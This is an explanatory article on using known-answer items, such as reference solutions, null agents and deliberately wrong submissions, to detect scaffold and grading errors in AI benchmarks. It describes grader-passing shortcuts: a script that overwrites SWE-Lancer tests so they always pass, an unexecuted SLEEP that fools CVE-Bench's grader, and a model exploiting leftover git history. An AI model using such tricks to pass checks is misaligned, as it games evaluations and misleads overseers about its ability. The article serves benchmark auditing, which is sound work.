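# Known-answer items for finding and removing scaffold and grading errors in AI capability evaluations

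## What does a benchmark score measure besides the model's ability?

Developers and outside evaluators usually measure an AI system's abilities by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and reporting the share it gets right. That score depends on the model, but also on the software that gives the model each task, the rule that extracts the answer from the model's text, and the grader that marks the answer right or wrong. An error in any of these last three changes the score without any change in the model. The part of a score that comes from the procedure rather than the model's ability is called an artifact. One way to find artifacts is to run the evaluation on known-answer items, cases for which the evaluators fixed the correct outcome before the run.

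Artifacts can be very large. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the language model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the maximum length of the reply. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The problem is obvious at eight tokens, but a limit of 256 looks much more reasonable, and the model still scored only 51.55% with it, with 59.2% of replies reaching the limit.

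### From the prompt to the percentage

In a GSM8K-style question, a model might have to calculate the total cost of nine notebooks at two dollars each. The answer is 18 dollars. There are five steps between this question and a published percentage, and an error at any of them can lower or raise the score.

A benchmark question reaches the model through a scaffold, the prompts, tools and control software that the model uses to work on a task. Many sources call this a "harness", a word that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) also uses for the programs that run the whole evaluation. Even in a simple test, where the scaffold adds little more than an instruction and a few worked examples, its details can change the score. When Verma put the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy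 ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the examples' original order gave the lowest score. A scaffold can also expose information that helps the model unfairly. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage from the git history, the record of code changes, left by earlier attempts. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found in its own tests that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.16% of coding tasks under a standard harness and 82.03% under a strict one, and it attributes the difference to access to known fixes.

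When the model then writes its reply, a short token limit may stop it at "nine notebooks at two dollars each make", and it loses the point. A model can also gain a point it shouldn't, by repeating an answer it saw with the question during training. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) count such memorization among the things that benchmark scores mix up with ability. The repeated "18" is a correct answer, so no check on the later steps will catch it.

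The next step is answer extraction, in which a rule picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the model writes that the notebooks cost $18 and leave $2 change, a rule that takes the last number returns 2, even if the question asked for the cost. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same stored replies and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. The lowest-scoring rule had often picked an intermediate result. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) reports an error that raised scores on MMAD, a benchmark of questions about pictures of industrial parts. Asked whether a part was defective, a model replied "The object is a nail." The scoring program had to match every reply to one of the available options, so it chose the one with the most similar spelling, "Yes", and gave the model a point. For two of the five models in the study, this rule produced scores 21 and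 22 percentage points higher than a stricter rule that marks replies it cannot parse as wrong. The two rules agreed exactly for the other three models, which answered with a clean option letter. The stricter rule also rejects some correct answers. Of 110 replies it could not parse that people then read, 17% stated the correct option in words.

The grader then marks the extracted answer. A grader may be a person, a set of software tests, a program that compares the answer with a key, or another language model (called an LLM judge). Truong and colleagues report that GSM8K grading has marked "$7.00" wrong and "$7" right for the same question. Graders can also be too lenient. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, reports that TauBench, a benchmark for agents (models that act through tools over many steps), counted empty responses as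 successes.

A question that no correct answer can pass lowers every model's average score if it stays in the denominator. Truong and colleagues estimate that about 8.8% of GSM8K items have faulty wording, keys or grading. They also print a ranking in which one model rises from 80.9% to 94.6% after these items are removed. Removal alone cannot explain that rise, because even if the model had failed every one of them, its score would increase only to 88.7%. Leaving unreadable replies out of the average has the opposite effect and inflates scores. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out, but this made little difference because only 71 of its 102,048 replies were dropped. The effect would have been much larger in the MMAD study, where Pixtral-12B gave no option letter on 489 of 1,670 questions. It scored 44.4% with those counted as wrong and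 would have scored about 63% without them.

### Ability, performance and score

Readers of a benchmark result mostly want to know the model's ability, or capability, which is what it can do on tasks of this kind whether or not the test brings it out. Researchers dispute what exactly a capability is, but they agree that no test shows it directly. An evaluation can at best observe the performance of the model with its scaffold, which is the share of tasks that the two together really solve. The observed score is the number produced by extraction, grading and averaging.

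*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a thermometer to explain the gap between score and ability. People trust the height of the mercury as a measure of temperature because they understand how mercury responds to heat. For most benchmarks, nobody has a comparable account of how ability turns into a percentage. Specialists in school testing use the term construct-irrelevant variance for score differences caused by something other than the trait being tested. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists formatting artifacts, quirks of the answer key and leakage as likely sources of this variance in AI benchmarks.

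A case from December 2025 shows the difference between a model's ability, its performance and its score. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the leaderboard's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The model's ability was the same but it performed better, so the 42% had understated what it could do. The team then regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. This raised the score to 95% without any change in performance. The 95% may be too high, because the team mostly checked tasks still counted as unsolved, where corrections can only raise the score.

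The 36-point gap between the two scaffolds cannot be used as a fixed correction for other models' scores. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that with the older Opus 4.1, the standard scaffold beat Claude Code by almost 10 points. On some benchmarks, the scaffold accounts for nearly all of the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes one on which a script without any language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for the leading agents. Pooling many benchmarks does not remove the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates one capability score per model from many tests, acknowledges that its estimates still depend on the prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets used in those tests.

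### A grader's two kinds of error

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one, and it takes two numbers to describe how often it does each. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the grader marks correct. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use as their example a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose it marks 100 answers, of which 60 are truly correct:

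| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Truly incorrect | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All answers | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The reported score is 66%, six points above the true 60%, because the judge wrongly passes 12 answers and wrongly fails 6. If a stronger model answers 90 of the 100 items correctly, the same judge passes 81 of those answers and 3 of the 10 incorrect ones, so the score is 84%, six points too low. At a true accuracy of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is correct, although about 15 of the 100 answers are marked incorrectly. The judge also reduces the gap between the two models from 30 points to 18.

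Evaluators often quote an LLM judge's agreement with human graders, but that figure does not show this. The same judge agrees with the truth on 82 answers in the first case and 88 in the second, only because the mix of correct and incorrect answers changed.

### Items with a known outcome

Filling in such a table requires knowing which answers are truly correct, and an ordinary run doesn't provide that information. If the notebook question is marked wrong, the model may have erred, the grader may have rejected a good answer, or the question or its key may be defective. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures on physics benchmarks into these same classes, which requires auditing each case. Comparing two scoring rules takes less work, but it can only show that the choice of rule matters, not which rule is right. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*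 (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, a model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its answers had to match the key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

A known-answer item tests extraction and grading without running a model. For a problem whose answer is 18 dollars, the evaluator submits "18", "$18.00" and "The notebooks cost 18 dollars", which should all pass, and "17" and an empty reply, which should both fail. If "$18.00" fails, the model cannot be the cause. For agent tasks, Anthropic recommends a reference solution, a known working output that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is solvable and the graders are set up properly.

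This inference depends on the evaluator's own answer, which may be wrong. Even when the test finds no errors, it covers only the forms of answer that someone thought to try. When the CORE-Bench team built its benchmark, the best agents solved around 20% of the tasks and the grading looked sound. Many of the errors surfaced only later, when stronger agents began to reach correct results in ways the designers had not foreseen.

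### Detecting, repairing and correcting

A single failed known-answer item is enough to detect a fault. It does not reveal how many of the model's answers the fault affected.

To repair the fault, evaluators change the procedure so that the error no longer occurs, then score again. They can rescore the stored replies if the fault was a bad extraction rule or a rigid answer key, but they have to run the model again if a short token limit or a leaked git history affected the replies themselves.

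An LLM judge will make some mistakes however carefully its instructions are written, and human graders are too expensive to replace it on every answer. Evaluators can instead correct the score statistically. They collect a calibration set, a sample of answers with trusted labels, and use it to estimate how often the judge accepts incorrect answers and rejects correct ones. ("Calibration" here does not refer to the accuracy of a model's stated confidence.) From these error rates and the raw score, they estimate the score that an error-free grader would have given on average. In the table above, this changes the score from 66% to 60%. The correction applies only to the total and does not identify which 12 incorrect answers got credit. It also adds uncertainty from the calibration set, so it is usually better to repair a fault when that is possible.

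### Older forms of the idea

Laboratories run positive and negative controls, which are samples known to contain or lack a substance, alongside the samples they want to test. For instance, *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* calculates an antibody test's sensitivity from the share of positive controls that test positive.

The statistical correction comes from epidemiology. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. In a group of pregnant people in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV, and the corrected figure was 2.4%. The corrected figure had a standard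 error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people known to be free of the virus.

Companies that pay online workers to label data mix in questions with known answers and discount the work of people who get the known-answer questions wrong. School testing uses common items, also called anchor items, to put two versions of a test on one scale. If the groups taking each version do equally well on the shared questions but differ on the rest, the versions probably differ in difficulty.

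The practice has no single name in AI evaluation. Anthropic refers to reference solutions, Lee and colleagues to a calibration dataset, and Verma to labeled examples for validating an extractor. The relevant work is spread across research on LLM judges, benchmark audits, agent scaffolds and test theory.

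## Which kinds of known-answer items are there, and what does each one reveal?

A known-answer item replaces the model, its answer or the information it works from with something whose result the evaluator can predict. The choice of replacement determines which faults the item can reveal. Giving the grader a finished answer can't reveal a broken tool, because no tool runs. A program that does nothing, run in place of the model, goes through the whole evaluation, so an unexpected score may come from the task, the tools or the grader, and the evaluator has to find out which.

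| Kind of item | What the evaluator feeds in, and where | Expected outcome | What a deviation proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | A known working answer, given to the grader or carried out step by step in the task's environment | Pass | The task, its environment or the grader blocks correct work |
| Deliberately wrong submission | An empty, invented or slightly altered answer, given to answer extraction or the grader | Fail | The grader accepts wrong answers of that type |
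| Null agent | A program that does no useful work, run in place of the model | Zero, or chance level on multiple-choice questions | Some tasks give credit for nothing |
| Scripted policy | A program that follows fixed rules and contains no language model, run in place of the model | A score far below that of capable models | The tasks can be passed without the ability they are supposed to measure |
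| Task with information withheld | A real model, given the task without a document that it needs | Fail | The answer leaked or can be guessed, or the grader is too lenient |
| Real answers labelled by people | Stored model answers, given to answer extraction and the grader | The same mark as the label | The evaluation and the label disagree, so one of them is wrong |

In every row, the evaluator must first rule out a mistake in the known answer. Researchers have also trained models to have a known hidden skill, to test whether an evaluation brings it out.

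### Reference solutions

A reference solution exposes faults that make a task impossible or cause correct work to fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist calls for each benchmark to include an "oracle solver", a program that solves every task automatically. They assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and judged that six had one.

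OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, was one of the four benchmarks without a reference solution. Some of its tasks use live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. This lowered one agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. A reference solution run regularly would have started to fail when the websites changed.

A task may have several correct solutions, and a reference solution tests only one of them. One task in BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, is to find the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie for smallest, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. BIRD compares a query's results with those of its reference query, so the reference query always passes and the other fails whenever there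 is a tie. To find this fault, the evaluator has to submit a second correct query that works differently.

### Deliberately wrong submissions

A grader that passes everything will also pass every reference solution, so evaluators need wrong answers too. An empty answer tests whether the grader gives credit by default. An invented answer in the right format tests whether the grader checks the content or only the format. A correct answer with one value changed is usually the hardest to catch, because the grader has to compare that value.

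Zhu and colleagues, who wrote the checklist, found this weakness in the grader for CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause if a condition is true and works out the database's contents from the delays. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log. A query can contain that command without executing it, so agents could pass by adding it anywhere. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated performance by about 33 percentage points. A single wrong submission with a SLEEP that never runs is enough to expose the fault.

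Mock attacks run to check the task setup revealed another fault in CVE-Bench. One task required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed it every time because they were on the same internal network as the server and could contact it directly. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked this route.

Wrong submissions can miss a fault if they are too obviously wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, includes a task about a curve-fitting function that mishandled missing data. The task's tests cover only rows in which both the x and y values are missing. One agent's patch drops missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if different numbers of values remain. This incorrect patch passed the tests. A submission that crashed on all missing data would have failed them, making the tests look adequate.

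*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a much larger test of this kind, on the grader of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In BFCL, a model reads a request and writes the command that calls the right software function. For example, a request for tomorrow's weather in Paris requires the name of the weather function, the city and the date. Without running the command, the grader breaks it into parts and compares them with a specification.

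The test used 400 entries, with five submissions for each. One was the correct call, and the other four each had one error: a changed value, invented content, a wrong name or no arguments. The grader passed all 400 correct calls and rejected all 1,600 wrong ones. The test needed no language model and finished within seconds.

This is good evidence that the grader applies its specification correctly. It does not show that an accepted command would work when run, and the researchers limit their conclusion to "specification compliance". They also did not test BFCL's scaffold, and recorded it as "not probed" so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

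### How much a clean result rules out

A clean result is weaker evidence than a deviation, because the grader may still make the error occasionally. Running more trials lowers the error rate that could go unnoticed.

Suppose a grader wrongly passes a certain type of wrong answer with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

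p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

For 400 trials, the bound is about 0.75%. If the grader passed more than 0.75% of calls with a changed value, there would have been less than a 5% chance of a clean result. Even if a tenth of a model's answers contained a changed value, an error rate within this bound would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the model's score.

The bound applies to each type of submission separately. Pooling all 2,000 BFCL submissions would give a bound of 0.15%, but only on the average error rate across the five types. A grader that passed 0.7% of changed values and made no other errors would have an average error rate of 0.14%, which is within that bound.

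A small test can't rule out a high error rate. The same researchers gave five invented answers to the grader of GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and it rejected all of them. With only five trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers is still 45%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. BFCL's grader gives a given call the same mark every time, so submitting one call 400 times would count as a single trial. The 400 entries contain different requests, but if some closely resemble each other, the real bound is higher than 0.75%. The bound applies to similar entries that nobody tested, since the marks for the tested submissions are already known.

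Even many trials test only whether the grader catches the planted errors. A grader that rejects every changed city might still accept a command that lists the right values in the wrong places. Reading the grader's code is sometimes a better way to check for such errors than running more trials.

### Why a do-nothing agent beat a real one

τ-bench shows how a grader can pass these checks while the benchmark still gives credit for nothing. It tests customer-service agents in two settings, an airline with 50 tasks and a shop with 115. A language model plays the customer. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's reply contains a required piece of text.

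*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a test of this grader on stored records of earlier runs. A record that had originally passed scored 1.0 when the researchers replayed it. When they changed the content of one database entry that the agent had written, but kept its format, the score fell to 0. A record with a wrong required answer also scored 0. The researchers replayed only a few records, but the grader should also detect other wrong entries, because it reduces the whole database to a short code that changes when any entry changes.

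Zhu and colleagues ran a null agent that stopped as soon as each task began, without reading the customer's message. It passed 6.0% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. That airline score was higher than the 35% they report for an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Zhu's slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* give the same 35% for a different model, o3-mini-high.

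A null agent, which does nothing, passes some τ-bench tasks because the benchmark includes requests that an agent should refuse. For example, a customer may ask for a refund on a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. A competent agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The null agent also leaves it unchanged. The grader correctly compares the agent's final database state with the expected one, but for these tasks the expected state is the same as the starting state.

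The replay with a changed entry could not reveal this, because it tested whether the grader notices a wrong change, and the faulty tasks require no change. Zhu and colleagues call these two properties outcome validity and task validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if the grader's mark shows whether the agent completed the task, and task validity if only an agent with the relevant ability can complete the task.

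The null agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), so a pass on those tasks is weak evidence of ability. Evaluators can report the other 31 tasks separately, or change the 19 so that the agent has to state why it refused. Subtracting 38 points from a real agent's score would not correct it, because a competent agent earns the same points by refusing for the right reason. Subtraction would also give the GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%, a negative score.

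The problem is worse for τ-bench's measure of reliability, the share of tasks an agent passes in every one of several attempts. Real agents tend to score lower as the number of attempts grows, but the null agent does the same thing every time, so its score stays at 38%.

Members of UIUC Kang Lab, the research group that led the work, have since released a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from reaching 38%, according to the lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* page. The 2026 replay study still found that an empty record passes 5 of the 115 shop tasks. However, the study's summary of results lists τ-bench as passing the check for credit given to empty submissions, and the five tasks appear only in an appendix.

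τ-bench also had faults that neither replays nor a null agent would reliably find. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks counts 24 of the 50 with known problems, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If the key is wrong, a replayed record that matches the key still passes. The team also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks, and Sierra's *τ-Bench* page announces more than 75 task fixes in the benchmark's latest version.

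### Scripts that look for a shortcut

A null agent finds only tasks that give credit for doing nothing. To find other shortcuts, evaluators can write a script that follows a fixed rule. Zhu and colleagues wrote one for τ-bench that replied with the entire database. The script passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, slightly more than the null agent. The extra passes came from tasks where the grader searches the reply for required text, which the full database is bound to contain.

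They also describe a script that would score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, without doing any of them. The benchmark keeps its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent can reach. The agent can't read the files without the password, but it can list their names and overwrite them. The script replaces each test with one that always passes.

Such a script can prove that a shortcut exists, but evaluators have to read the records of the models' runs to find out whether any model used it. A low score is weak evidence that there is no shortcut, since it only shows that this script failed. Scripts are more informative when they follow a sensible strategy for the task. On ComtradeBench, for example, a script that used no language model scored within a point of the best agents.

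Benchmark developers rarely publish scores for trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA reported one, and its trivial agent was a search engine.

### Withholding the information a task needs

Evaluators can test whether a real model has found a way around a task, such as remembering the answer or guessing it from the instructions, by withholding a document that the model should need to solve it. Null agents and scripts cannot reveal these workarounds.

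*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 tasks built this way. Each comes with a short document of arbitrary rules, such as dividing by 235 where most people would use 240. A capable model could produce a sensible answer without the document, but it would have no reason to pick 235. The instructions were identical in both conditions, character for character. They also told the agent to follow common conventions if it found no specification, so that it would submit an answer instead of giving up. A program then compared the answer with the exact correct values.

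Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times in each condition, using Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. It passed 68.0% of runs with the document and none without it. On one task, it also received a plausible document with false rules and failed all five runs.

The runs without the document are the known-answer items here, because they are expected to fail. A pass would have meant that the rule had leaked into the task, that the model could guess it, or that the grader accepted merely sensible answers. The runs with the false document test whether any document of this type helps, perhaps by showing the model what form the answer should take. If that were enough, some of those runs should have passed.

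None of the 75 runs passed. They were five repeats of each of 15 tasks, and repeats of the same task tend to have the same result. Counting each task only once gives an upper bound of 18% on the pass rate, compared with 3.9% if all 75 runs were independent. The false document was tested in only five runs on one task, so the evidence from it is much weaker.

The 68.0% pass rate with the document cannot be checked in the same way because it has no fixed expected value. The model, the scaffold or the task may have caused the 24 failures in those 75 runs. Tian and colleagues do not claim to separate the model's use of the document from its ability to find files and operate tools. A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, passed only 22.7% of runs with the same documents, but it used a different scaffold.

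Some of the documents supplied a difficult algorithm instead of an arbitrary rule. A strong model might work out the algorithm itself, so a pass without the document would not prove a leak. The team also kept only seven of the 15 tasks, partly because the model had never solved them without the document, so the same runs are not independent evidence that those seven tasks are sound. New runs would be needed, since with five runs per condition a single different result changes a pass rate by 20 percentage points.

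### Real answers labelled by people

Some graders are difficult to test with prepared submissions. ToolBench, a benchmark for using online services, relies on an LLM judge and has no stored correct answers, so evaluators have nothing to build a reference solution from and no correct answer in which to change a single value. They can instead collect real model answers, have people grade them, and compare those grades with the judge's.

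Real answers also contain mistakes that evaluators might not think to plant. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. One agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive takes 8. The LLM judge accepted this answer, but a person who added the two times would have got 53 and marked it wrong.

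When a judge and a label disagree, the label may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of the judge's accuracy and of whether it gives the same answer the same mark each time, as well as evidence that it agrees with people.

The main advantage of labelled answers is that they show how often errors occur in practice. The BFCL test shows that the grader rejects calls with a changed value, but not how often a model makes such calls. A random sample of a model's answers contains each type of mistake about as often as the model makes it, so the sample can serve as a calibration set for that model. The estimated error rates may not hold for a model that makes different mistakes.

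Random samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one answer in 100, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A planted item can expose the same fault with a single submission, but only if the evaluator already suspects the fault exists.

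## How are the items built, and who checks that their answers are right?

A known-answer item makes a sound grader look faulty if the answer its author set is wrong. Wrong answers are common even in well-known benchmarks. Audits in 2026 found serious errors in at least 16% of the tasks in one benchmark, about 30% in another and 42% in a third.

### Getting an answer without the grader

Evaluators start with a fault they suspect, because the fault determines what the item must contain. If they suspect that a grader rejects unusual notation, they need correct answers in several notations. If they suspect that a website task no longer works, they need a complete solution to run through it.

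The correct answer then has to come from a source other than the grader being tested. An LLM judge that supplies the labels for its own test will tend to agree with them even where it is wrong. Item writers can generate the answer along with the question, prove it, or ask experts for it.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, generated tasks to test agents that operate a phone. A language model wrote 45 task templates, such as deleting every file of a certain type from a folder, and three phone users checked them. A seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, turns each template into a specific task, and three seeds per template gave 135 tasks. The program that puts the files on the phone also records which ones should be deleted, so nobody has to work out the answer afterwards. New seeds produce more tasks with little extra work, but a mistake in a template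 will affect every task made from it.

Proof suits problems such as timetabling, where a program called a constraint solver can find a timetable that meets every condition or prove that none exists. The proof applies only to the problem as the author encoded it. If the question allows "at most three" shifts a week but the code requires fewer than three, the solver correctly answers a different question from the one in the item.

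Many answers need human judgment. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,989 answers that one model had given to difficult science questions. Two annotators compared each answer with a reference answer, and a third person reviewed their labels. The annotators discussed disputed or unclear cases with the team that set the labelling standards, and they recorded typical cases to refine the rules. Under the final labels, 45% of the answers were correct.

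The rules define what "correct" means. VerifyBench treats "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and it labels a response "incorrect" if the model derives the right result but states a different one as its final answer. A teacher might give credit for the working, and a grader that followed that rule would appear to make errors on this set.

### Near misses and changes of format

Wrong answers, both absurd ones and near misses, should appear in the same formats as the correct answer, so that a difference in marks can only come from the content. For a question whose answer is sodium chloride, a small set might look like this:

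| | Formula or number | Words | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | NaCl | sodium chloride | The salt is sodium chloride. |
| Near miss | NaClO₃ | sodium chlorate | The salt is sodium chlorate. |
| Absurd | 42 | forty-two | The salt is forty-two. |

A sound grader accepts the answer in the first row and rejects the other two. If it rejects only the correct sentence, it probably has trouble finding an answer inside other text. If it accepts "NaClO₃", it may be comparing only the first four characters.

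Near misses need checking as carefully as correct answers, because a small change sometimes leaves an answer correct. If the expected answer is y = 2x + 1, then x = (y − 1)/2 is equivalent, but x = y/2 − 1 is wrong. A changed number may also fall within the rounding that the question allows.

Labels can be wrong when the answers in a pair differ in format as well as correctness. In RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that compare answers, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found many pairs in which the supposedly better answer was deliberately brief and the other was detailed but contained a planted flaw. When the missing detail was a bigger drawback than the flaw, the label was wrong, and a judge that reasonably chose the detailed answer lost a point.

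### What a reference solution can and cannot confirm

Before using a task, its author should run a reference solution through it. Gu and colleagues wrote their reference solutions with the help of a language model. They required each solution to pass the grader and to find the answer by exploring the phone, not by taking it from the grader's source code. A solution that copied its answer from the code would pass even if that answer were wrong.

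They allowed up to five attempts per task and used the grader's feedback between attempts. This weakens the check, since feedback can steer a solution towards whatever the grader accepts. Three outside professionals therefore reviewed every solution.

They found solutions for 103 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, an existing benchmark. The other 13 may not be broken, because the solutions used only text commands and some tasks involve reading receipts from photos or drawing by hand.

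The bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench comes with a reference solution for every task. Each task consists of a bug report from a public project and the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. That fix, called the gold patch, should pass the tests if the software is set up properly, so a failure can reveal a broken installation. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research institute Epoch AI, says the institute uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. But the developers wrote the tests for their own fix, so a different correct fix may fail, as with BIRD's reference queries.

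### Two audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how many faults the reviewers missed.

The new audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

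- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. One test file imports a function called get_annotation. A model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails with an import error.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. The developers' fix for one mathematical function had resolved three bug reports, and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.
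- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which a strong model had kept failing and which were therefore more likely to be broken than the rest. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are broken, and there may be more among the 362 that were not audited. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure progress.

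An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because those tests help models pass. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the original software projects to review patches that had passed the tests. It reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would not have accepted many of these patches into their projects. Those projects covered 95 of the 500 tasks. A rejection does not always mean that the tests were wrong, because maintainers can also reject working code that is badly written.

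OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then ran two separate reviews of the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and then a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and reached their own view before they saw the automated analysis.

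| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%.

Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so they leave out any broken tasks the filter missed. They could also be too high, because the engineers may have called some sound tasks broken. OpenAI doesn't mention giving them tasks known to be sound, which would have shown how often they make that mistake. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That range is lower, but it excludes tasks whose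 only flaw is overly lenient tests, since those are still solvable.

### How FrontierMath's known error rate rose from 5% to 42%

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take researchers hours or days to solve. Its answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

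Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Since 338 problems remain, the original set must have had 350, and errors affected 42% of them. The error rate was about 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest.

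The 2024 sample came from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the 5% and the 42% do not cover exactly the same problems. Still, the difference is so large that the second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. Following a plausible solution is easier than solving the problem again, and a reviewer with limited time may not notice one bad step.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for models across the board after the corrections, while their ranking stayed similar. Wrong answer keys on hard-to-guess problems would be expected to lower scores this way, because a model that solves such a problem gets no credit, and hardly any model gains a point by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

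The errors had also distorted conclusions about what models could not do. Epoch AI had assumed an error rate of 10% when it estimated that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time, but some of those problems probably seemed out of reach only because they contained errors.

### Finding suspect items from many models' answers

Reviewing hundreds of problems by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors look for ways to decide which items to check first. One way is to compare the answers of many models. If an item's labeled answer is right, stronger models should give it more often than weaker ones. If they give it less often, the label is suspect.

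Land and Bikel turned this idea into a statistical test, using item response theory, a method from school testing. They modelled the probability that a model gives the labelled answer to an item as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

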